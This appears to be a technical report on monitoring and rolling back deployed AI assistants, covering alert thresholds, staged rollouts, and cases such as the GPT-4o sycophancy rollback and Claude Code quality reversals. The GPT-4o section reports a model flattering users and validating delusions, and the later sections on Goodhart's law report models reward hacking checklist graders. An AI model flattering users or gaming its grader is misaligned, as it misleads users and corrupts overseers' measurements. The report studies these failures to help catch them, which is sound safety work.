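A group with its own target needs its own alert, but a small group provides little data. If 5% of users write in Spanish, an hourly sample of 5,000 conversations includes about 250 of theirs, and at the target rate of 0.10%, 0.25 of those would be expected to contain an unsafe response. The developer would have to set the alert at four unsafe responses per hourly sample, which is 16 times the target rate, and would take about 24 days on average to detect a doubling of the unsafe rate.

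Counting over a whole day works better. The expected count is six, the alert threshold is 16, and the average delay in noticing a doubling falls to between six and seven days. The developer can shorten the delay further by grading more Spanish conversations. It could also combine several small groups, as Google suggests for small services, but then a complete failure in one group might not raise the combined rate enough to set off the alert.

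Extra alerts add false alarms, just as extra metrics do in a release test. If a team tracks three metrics for each of 20 groups, and each metric gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the team will get more than one false alarm a day. Google advises using the same alert settings across services so that people can manage them. For an assistant, this should mean using the same false-alarm rate for groups of similar importance. Using the same count as the threshold would be far too strict for large groups and too lax for small ones.

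### Slow drift

Some faults grow too gradually for an hourly alert to catch. Comparing each week only with the one before can miss them too, as can comparing each release only with its predecessor. An unsafe rate that grows by 3% a week will never set off an alert for a 20% weekly rise, but it will double in about 24 weeks. A weekly alert should instead compare the rate with the target or another fixed reference.

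Longer windows also make small rises easier to detect, because a rate measured over more time varies less by chance. With a 0.10% target and a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per check, the hourly alert threshold is 0.28%, while a daily one would be about 0.13% and a 30-day one about 0.105%. If the rate rose to 0.15% and stayed there, the hourly alert would take 46 hours on average to go off, while the daily alert would have a 97% chance of going off after the first full day. A developer needs both, since the hourly alert is much faster when something breaks badly.

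Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. With the hourly alert at 14, the chance of at least one over 30 days is about 40%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer checks. It combines a small number of human labels with labels from a monitoring model. In one experiment, a small model began to receive questions that were too hard for it. The method detected this significantly sooner than the alternative, and the chance of a false alarm stayed below the chosen limit of 15%.

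Apparent drift in the assistant may instead come from the grader or the users. Regrading a fixed set of labelled responses every week shows whether the grader has changed. Running a fixed set of prompts through the assistant shows whether its behaviour has changed. If neither has changed, users are probably asking different things.

### How OpenAI measures rare, sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published alongside the addendum, describes in unusual detail how OpenAI measured something rare in live use. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what distress looks like in a conversation and how the assistant should respond, and had mental health experts review them. It then estimated how often such conversations occur and how often the responses fall short. The table gives these estimates, along with the fall in poor responses from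 the August version of GPT-5 to the October version.

| Signs in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in poor responses in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

The middle columns describe users rather than failures by the assistant, since someone may mention suicidal thoughts and get an excellent response. For suicide, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users and messages appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice.

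OpenAI must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It warns that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly affect the numbers, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change. A sudden jump in these figures could therefore come from a new definition or detector, so a developer who uses them for alerts should run the old detector alongside the new one for a while.

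Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time. With this much disagreement, a small change in the measured rate of bad responses may reflect who did the grading.

An alert threshold has to come from live measurements, because error rates on OpenAI's difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use, and even its simulated launches can miss a large change. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 Thinking would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 responses, slightly below the 12.6 they had measured for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the live rate was 32.1. If a developer checked 5,000 randomly chosen responses an hour with a perfect grader and set the alert at five cases in an hour, it would take about 42 hours on average to notice a rise of that size.

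Grading conversations picked out by a classifier would reveal a problem faster than grading a random sample. Suppose the invented assistant receives 10 million messages a day and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts, as in OpenAI's estimate. A classifier that found them all would pick out about 208 an hour. If 5% of the replies were bad, the developer would expect about ten bad replies an hour and would notice a doubling of that rate in about three hours. But this sample would leave out any conversations the classifier misses, so the developer should keep grading a random sample too.

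### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows what can happen when measurements are too noisy. Three separate infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025.

The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when it sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. Users began reporting worse answers early that month, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began.

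The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on 2 September. The other sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word. Anthropic reversed that change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. Anthropic had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

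Anthropic says it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Its tests didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made the bugs harder to investigate. These rules protect users, but a developer that follows similar ones may not be able to grade 5,000 live conversations an hour.

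An average would have missed the first bug while it affected only 0.8% of requests. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misdirected answers were, but if their correctness fell by 10 percentage points, average correctness would fall by only 0.08 points. A developer whose assistant normally scored 90% and who graded 5,000 conversations an hour would need about nine days of grading for a good chance of detecting this. If the bug affected 16% of requests, the average would fall by 1.6 points, which the developer would probably detect within an hour or two.

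The problem would have shown up much sooner if each group of servers had been graded separately, because a sample of 250 conversations from the wrongly used servers would normally be enough to reveal a 10-point fall. The harm was also uneven across users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some people got many bad answers.

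Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems, and asked users to keep reporting problems. The testing changes address the right weaknesses, but Anthropic didn't say what result would trigger an alert.

### Values that companies publish

AI companies rarely publish their alert thresholds. OpenAI's account of sensitive conversations and Anthropic's postmortem contain none. Google recommends burn rates, but they are for ordinary online services.

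A detection limit from OpenAI's research is the closest figure to an alert threshold that an AI company has published. Before looking at GPT-5.4's live results, Williams and colleagues stated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to find it reliably. They assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. To be confident of ten appearances, they needed an expected count of about 20, which gave a limit of roughly 0.003% of conversations. The limit is useful to publish, but it describes what a study could detect and doesn't commit OpenAI to acting when a rate rises.

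Some thresholds may be worth keeping secret, since an attacker who knew how many harmful requests set off an alert could stay just below that number. This argument is much weaker for correctness and over-refusal, where nobody gains by staying below the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them. Even for safety, a developer could publish how quickly it expects to notice a doubling of the unsafe rate without revealing the count that triggers the alert.

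## Rolling back, and two updates that were reversed

A rollback changes the assistant for every user, so it needs stronger evidence than an alert does. For the invented assistant, a rollback required 16 unsafe responses in an hour's sample, while an alert required 12. How much stronger the evidence should be depends on what the developer would lose by reverting.

### What reverting costs

The most obvious loss is whatever the update improved. Suppose a new version of the invented assistant gives 100,000 more right answers a day than its predecessor, but also more unsafe responses. When the developer chose candidate B over A, it gave up about 50 right answers for each unsafe response it avoided. At that ratio, reverting is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 2,000 unsafe responses a day, which is a rise of 0.02 percentage points. If the update had added 300,000 right answers, the break-even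 rise would be 0.06 points. If it had added none, any real rise would justify reverting. One alert threshold can therefore serve every release, but the rollback threshold should depend on what the release achieved. (If the rise takes the assistant over its 0.10% limit, the developer still has to fix the fault. The ratio only helps it decide whether to revert in the meantime.)

Reverting can also break things. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should test the rollback procedure in advance instead of assuming they can restore an old prompt. The old version may need older tools and settings, and may be unable to read what the new version saved in memory. If the new version has sent emails or changed records in other systems, restoring the old model won't undo that. Developers should identify such actions before release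 and control them more strictly.

Users also get attached to particular versions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) describes protests after OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, including from a user who planned to cancel their subscription. OpenAI faced a similar backlash when it retired GPT-4o. Those users had had months to get used to a model. They would be far less attached to an update that had been live for a weekend, so attachment is mostly a reason to revert early. OpenAI also says it generally retires models that are two generations old to free up computing capacity, so a developer who waits too long may have no earlier version to restore.

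*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) turns some of these considerations into explicit rules for simpler predictive models. The rules penalize a rollback four times as heavily as an alert. A retrained model first handles 20% of the traffic, and the system restores the old model if the new one's accuracy is lower by more than a set margin. The old model also stays if neither is clearly better. After a rollback, the system normally pauses retraining so that it doesn't keep releasing and withdrawing the same faulty update. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the pause can end early once the data are clean.

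Being able to roll back did not always improve Sadeghian and colleagues' results. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it the rollback, gave better overall results on 11 of 13 data streams. The trials presumably delayed good models more often than they stopped bad ones. Sadeghian and colleagues also note that checking the new model repeatedly during the trial makes a false rollback more likely.

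### Lesser responses

A developer who finds a fault has several options short of reverting.

| Response | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the rollout | Works at once and gives up the least | Users who already have the update still get the fault |
| Change the system prompt | Needs no training and keeps the rest of the update | May hide the fault instead of removing it |
| Reroute some requests to the old version | Keeps the update for everything else | The developer must know which requests to reroute and run both versions |
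| Tighten the safety filter | Quickly stops a known kind of harmful content | Adds false blocks and does little about wrong answers |

Halting a rollout is nearly always sensible when the cause of a fault is unclear. If the update has reached 10% of users, halting it stops the fault from reaching the other 90%, and the developer can keep comparing the two groups while it investigates.

A prompt change works best as a temporary measure. Goldman (2025) quotes a critic who warned that telling a model not to flatter might teach it to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". New instructions can also cause new faults. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running offline tests on every prompt change, then applying it to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Few developers would wait that long in an emergency, but they can still run the offline tests.

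Rerouting helps because an update that is better on average can still be worse for some requests. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small, openly available models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the updates broke between 17 and 40 of those solutions. Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could predict which answers an update would break. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' outputs helped more often with harder mathematics and code.

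Even with a useful signal, rerouting requests to the old version can do more harm than good, because it undoes the update's repairs as well as its errors. If the signal picks out 1,000 requests on which the update broke 60 answers and repaired 40, rerouting them all gains 20 correct answers, but with those two numbers swapped it loses 20.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system that can tighten a filter rapidly by releasing signatures, which are rules for recognising a known attack. Each detector version stays unchanged after release, so the developer can instantly return customers to an earlier one. The main risk is that a new detector will flag different requests from the old one and disrupt customers' work.

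Training a further correction into the model is slower than rolling back, and corrections can overshoot. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) tested an automated system that repeatedly retrains small models. When one model had only two failures left to fix, the system added 17 training examples aimed at them, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. The system went back to the earlier model instead of adding more examples. With a spam detector, successive fixes alternated between catching too little spam and blocking too many genuine messages.

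### Automatic rollback in Amazon SageMaker

Some hosting services can roll back automatically. Amazon SageMaker AI, AWS's service for building and running models, does this using alarms from CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. According to AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting*, SageMaker runs the old and new versions on separate groups of servers. It moves some of the traffic to the new version and waits for a set time, called the baking period. If any alarm goes off, SageMaker returns all traffic to the old version. Otherwise, it moves the rest of the traffic to the new version, waits through a final baking period and shuts down the old servers.

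Automatic rollback works only if the developer has created alarms. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* gives two examples. One alarm fires when the average rate of client errors is above a threshold for two ten-minute periods in a row. The other fires when the new version's average response time is above 100 milliseconds for two five-minute periods in a row. The error alarm covers the servers running both the old and new versions, so errors from the old version can also stop the release.

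Neither example measures whether the answers are good. If the assistant gives a parent the wrong dose of paracetamol, the server records a successful request. It does the same for flattery, needless refusals and unsafe advice. An update that made the assistant think less before answering would even improve its response time.

SageMaker also accepts custom metrics, so a developer could supply the grader's results and set an alarm at 16 confirmed unsafe responses an hour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests monitoring for unusual patterns of refusals and changes in which tools the assistant uses. With metrics like these, the baking period must be long enough to collect and grade a useful number of responses. Twenty minutes may be enough to find a broken server but far too short to find a fault that affects three responses out of 1,000.

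Copying the settings from AWS's example error alarm into a quality alarm would be risky. The example treats missing data as acceptable, so a quality alarm with the same setting would never cause a rollback when its grader stopped working. It also fires only when an average exceeds 1, which can't happen if the metric records 1 for an error and 0 for a success.

AWS lists set-ups that can't use automatic rollback, including those that run on one type of Amazon chip. For these, SageMaker moves all traffic at once and skips the final baking period. SageMaker also shuts down the old servers after a successful release, so a developer who finds a fault weeks later has to deploy the old version again.

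### What a staged rollout saves

Suppose an update raises the invented assistant's unsafe rate from 0.10% to 0.40%, and the developer takes two days to detect and reverse it. The assistant handles 10 million conversations a day. If everyone has the update, the extra unsafe responses are:

10,000,000 × 2 × (0.40% − 0.10%) = 60,000

If only 1% of traffic has the update, the number is 600. At 10%, it is 6,000.

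This calculation assumes that detection takes as long at 1% as it would after a full release. If the developer keeps grading 5,000 conversations an hour at random, only about 50 of them will come from the 1% group. With a threshold that has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the developer would have only about a 62% chance of noticing the fault even after two days. The average across all traffic would rise only from 0.10% to 0.103%, which is too little to help. The developer should sample the 1% group separately. Grading all of that group's conversations, about 4,200 an hour, would usually reveal the fault within an hour or two.

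Staging also delays the benefits of a good update. If the new version gives 100,000 more right answers a day, keeping it at 1% for two days withholds 198,000 of them. If one unsafe response is as bad as losing 50 right answers, that delay is as bad as about 4,000 unsafe responses. A 1% stage prevents 59,400 unsafe responses if the update has the fault above, so staging is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is more than about 7%. A much smaller chance would justify staging an update that might instead double the number of wrong answers, or one that can take irreversible actions.

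### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

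OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

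An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the new reward scores the flattering answer two points above the honest one. Training favours flattery once the new reward has more than half the main one's weight. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it called this explanation an early assessment.

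Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but approval was the wrong thing to measure. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether that impression was reason enough to hold back the update, and launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

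The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives a harsher account. A version with the internal name "HH" did best in A/B tests because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the testers were only vaguely uneasy, OpenAI mainly needed a better test, but if they named the fault before launch, it mainly needed to give someone the authority to stop the release.

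OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the rollout. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Everyone had the update for roughly three days before the rollback began and four before it finished.

The prompt change was a good choice of a response milder than a rollback, because OpenAI could make it within hours and didn't treat it as a solution. The rollback only partly solved the problem because, according to The Decoder, the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

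A longer first stage might have limited the damage. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a 1% stage would have reached five million people, enough to produce plenty of complaints over a weekend. But a small stage helps only if somebody reads the conversations or measures the right fault. OpenAI had already given the model to a small group in its A/B test and learned only that they liked it.

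OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, though a user can be satisfied for months with an assistant that flatters them.

The changes announced a few days later were more convincing. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models before launch, and publish known limitations even for minor updates. It also committed to blocking launches because of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have blocked the update. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, or who decides whether an objection is serious enough.

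### Claude Code, March and April 2026

A year later, Anthropic reversed three changes to Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in quality. The underlying models and the API that other businesses use were unaffected.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Intended effect |
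|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Faster answers |
| Old reasoning deleted too often | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Faster return to idle sessions |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Shorter answers |

Lowering the reasoning effort was a deliberate trade-off. With high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default and told users why.

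Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the effort setting easier to find instead of reversing the change, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April, after more customers said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks. It concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

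A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can refer to its reasons for previous edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster.

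The intended change did involve a trade-off. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to save money on idle sessions and was using speed as an excuse. But Anthropic never decided to accept the forgetfulness that users experienced. The program didn't work as designed, so no weighting of speed against quality could have prevented the problem.

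The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The length limit was another deliberate trade-off. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final responses. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing individual lines of the prompt to see their effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic removed it in the next release. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found similar instructions in the prompt afterwards, so the prompt may still have encouraged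 short answers.

Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt, gradual rollouts, and longer trial periods for anything that might make Claude less capable. It also wanted more of its staff to use the same version as the public. By October, much of this was routine. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that the team now tries to minimise human review time without raising the number of reverted changes or incidents. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of that post, staff usually get new behaviour first, and the public then gets it in two stages. The team can switch off many features without releasing a new version. A person must approve changes to the system prompt.

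@IT also reports that the number of code changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team had to revert fell by over 40%. This is encouraging, but if the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted a fifth more changes than before. A falling share can also mean that the team is noticing fewer of its mistakes.

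### Would a threshold have fired?

None of the four reversals began with an alert threshold that the company had published beforehand.

| Reversal | What prompted it | A threshold that might have fired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Two days of user feedback and internal signals | A limit on how often the model endorses false claims |
| Reasoning effort | Customers' stated preference | A limit on lost capability, if strict enough |
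| Caching bug | An investigation that found the cause | A limit on computing use or quality in resumed sessions |
| Length limit | A 3% drop in a broader test | A limit below 3% on that same test |

For GPT-4o, the approval metrics would have been misleading at any threshold, because users liked the faulty model. A small sycophancy test would have had a much better chance of catching the problem. If the old model endorsed a false claim in 10% of test prompts and the new one did so in 20%, OpenAI would have needed only about 200 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. VentureBeat reported at the time of the rollback that the developer Tim Duffy had already built a public sycophancy test, syco-bench. Syco-bench might not have caught this update, but its existence suggests that OpenAI could have built a similar test before the launch.

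The caching bug would have been hard to detect from average quality, since it affected only sessions that had been idle. Ordinary technical monitoring might have worked better, because deleting old reasoning forces the program to reprocess much of the conversation instead of reusing saved work. An alarm on how often this happened in resumed sessions could well have fired within a day or two. Developers could also track changes in behaviour, which doesn't require grading any answers. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away.

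The length limit is the clearest case for a numerical threshold. Anthropic reversed it as soon as a test showed a 3% drop, so the same test would probably have stopped the change before launch. But the threshold would have had to be tight enough to catch a drop that small. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robot software, tested a rule that restored the old version whenever performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. The study introduced three faults in each of four runs. The rule caught all nine faults in three runs but none in the fourth, where every drop stayed within 15%. A test before deployment rejected all twelve faults.

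OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off six months later. On 29 October 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the average response to health questions became about 12% shorter, while the length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. OpenAI disclosed these results and released the update. A rule against any significant loss of accuracy would have blocked the update, but a rule that allowed some loss in return for less flattery might have permitted it.

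No measurement could have settled the argument over reasoning effort. Anthropic had already found the loss in capability in its own tests and thought the extra speed was worth it, but many customers disagreed. Tracking, for example, the share of users who switched back to high effort would also have misled Anthropic, because most people never change a default. Public objections also prompted Anthropic to replace Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

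A written rule for the invented assistant might use these cases as follows:

> Notify the person on call if an hour's sample of 5,000 responses contains 12 confirmed unsafe ones, and roll back automatically at 16. Halt the rollout if correctness falls more than one percentage point below the old version's, or if the new version endorses users' false claims significantly more often. If two testers independently report the same fault, do not widen the rollout until someone has measured it. If customers object to a trade-off we chose deliberately, the people who approved it must review it within a week. Keep the old version ready to restore for 60 days.

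The 60 days would have covered even the change in reasoning effort, which Anthropic took 34 days to reverse. The one-week review wouldn't have settled which setting to choose, but it would have made Anthropic reconsider about a month sooner.

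## Why targets are hard to state in advance

People often change their definition of an unsafe response once they start reading real ones. The rollback rule for the invented assistant assumes that the developer can settle that definition, and decide how many unsafe responses are too many, before seeing any. Tests also change, users complain about qualities nobody measured, and some harms are too rare to weigh against anything else.

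### Learning the criteria while grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who had built products on language models write quality checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence each. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and to choose criteria with EvalGen, a tool that turns each criterion into an automatic check. They thought aloud as they worked.

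Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. One of the two also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, not because they thought the output was bad.

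People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. With the children's medicine question, for example, a grader might not think to require the maximum number of doses per day until they read an answer that leaves it out.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria eventually settle, because participants adapted theirs to the model's outputs, so a new model could start the process again. That is plausible, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test it. The participants were also volunteers with nothing at stake in a task about tweets. A medical team that has worked on one policy for months may have much firmer views.

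Later work partly supports this. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people who had used model graders a scoring task, such as triaging patients or screening CVs. These participants also worked out their criteria gradually as they looked at outputs, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The confirmation is modest because this study and the earlier one share several researchers and both used short sessions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbots reinterpreted the criteria they were given. Over two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

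Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. These changes look more like noise than a steady shift in standards. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable, which suggests that a developer can state its priorities in advance with more confidence than its exact cut-offs.

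Model graders can ignore a change in the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the responses unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did with one model and 32.2% with another. A team that rewrites a criterion therefore needs to check that its grader's verdicts change too.

The best way to handle criteria drift is to grade responses before setting the target. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. A developer could have its experts grade a few hundred responses from the current version, revise the criteria, regrade everything under the final wording and only then set the target. This deals with drift caused by inexperience, but the experts still can't anticipate a fault that only the next model will have.

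### Goodhart's law

A measure can also be sound when a developer chooses it but stop working once the developer relies on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

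| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure includes some error, so picking the highest score also picks lucky errors | The best of ten candidates is probably not as good as its score |
| Extremal | Heavy optimisation leaves the range in which the measure and the goal went together | Three extra details improve an answer, but thirty make it unreadable |
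| Causal | The measure and the goal share a cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding doesn't inform anyone |
| Adversarial | Someone or something manipulates the measure | A model learns to write text that fools the grader |

Regressional error is the easiest to correct. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread across candidates. A candidate that scores ten points above average is then, on average, only five points above average in true quality. A developer who knows how large these errors typically are can allow for this. Extremal error is more dangerous because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases, which makes the error harder to anticipate (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

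Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They trained a small model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. The reward climbed steadily, while the share of 320 test questions the model got right fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the drop came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Longer responses earned more reward even beyond the 256-token limit (a token is a word or part of one), so the model filled the space and the final line, which held the verdict, was cut off. No sensible developer would use this reward, but the rewards developers do use can also fail to penalize a missing answer.

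### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar effect with a much more reasonable measure. The researchers trained small models to satisfy checklists of medical criteria. A model grader checked each item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The smaller of two models improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on this kind of checklist, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

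When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the assistant should not bury its advice on seeking care in a long response.

The researchers identified the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless rephrasing. When the reward is a simple sum, a model can make up for missing the one decision that matters by adding several easy reminders.

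Shortening the answers by 42% didn't change the physicians' score, so length alone didn't explain the fall. Grouping the same criteria, and giving points for a group only if the response met all of them, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller redesign raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and the checklist score to 35.0. The physicians' score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, though that score came partly from cautious answers that skipped much of the checklist.

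Models graded all of these answers, so the figures don't directly measure clinical quality. But two graders that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. In writing and general dialogue, however, both graders preferred the trained model.

A better grader helps only up to a point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a medical model trained to satisfy a checklist of criteria. Three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the training grader had marked as newly met. With a weak grader, they unanimously rejected 39% of those judgements early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the strong grader, judges who saw the checklist preferred the trained model, while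 judges who didn't see it preferred the original, because the checklist omitted important faults.

Measures can still be useful to developers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the result of selecting on a measure depends on how extreme its errors can get compared with real differences in quality. If real quality has the more extreme values, selecting harder on the measure keeps improving quality. As the errors become more extreme, further selection becomes useless and then harmful.

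Training against a measure for hundreds of steps is much more likely to produce a model that exploits it than using the measure to choose among three finished candidates. A developer should therefore keep some release criteria out of training, as was done with the physicians' criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly graded the same responses with the training grader and with a stronger grader from a different model family, which is a useful way to detect exploitation. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is exploiting the measure, because a constant bias in either grader can't make one score rise while the other falls. OpenAI had no such independent check on sycophancy when it added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training.

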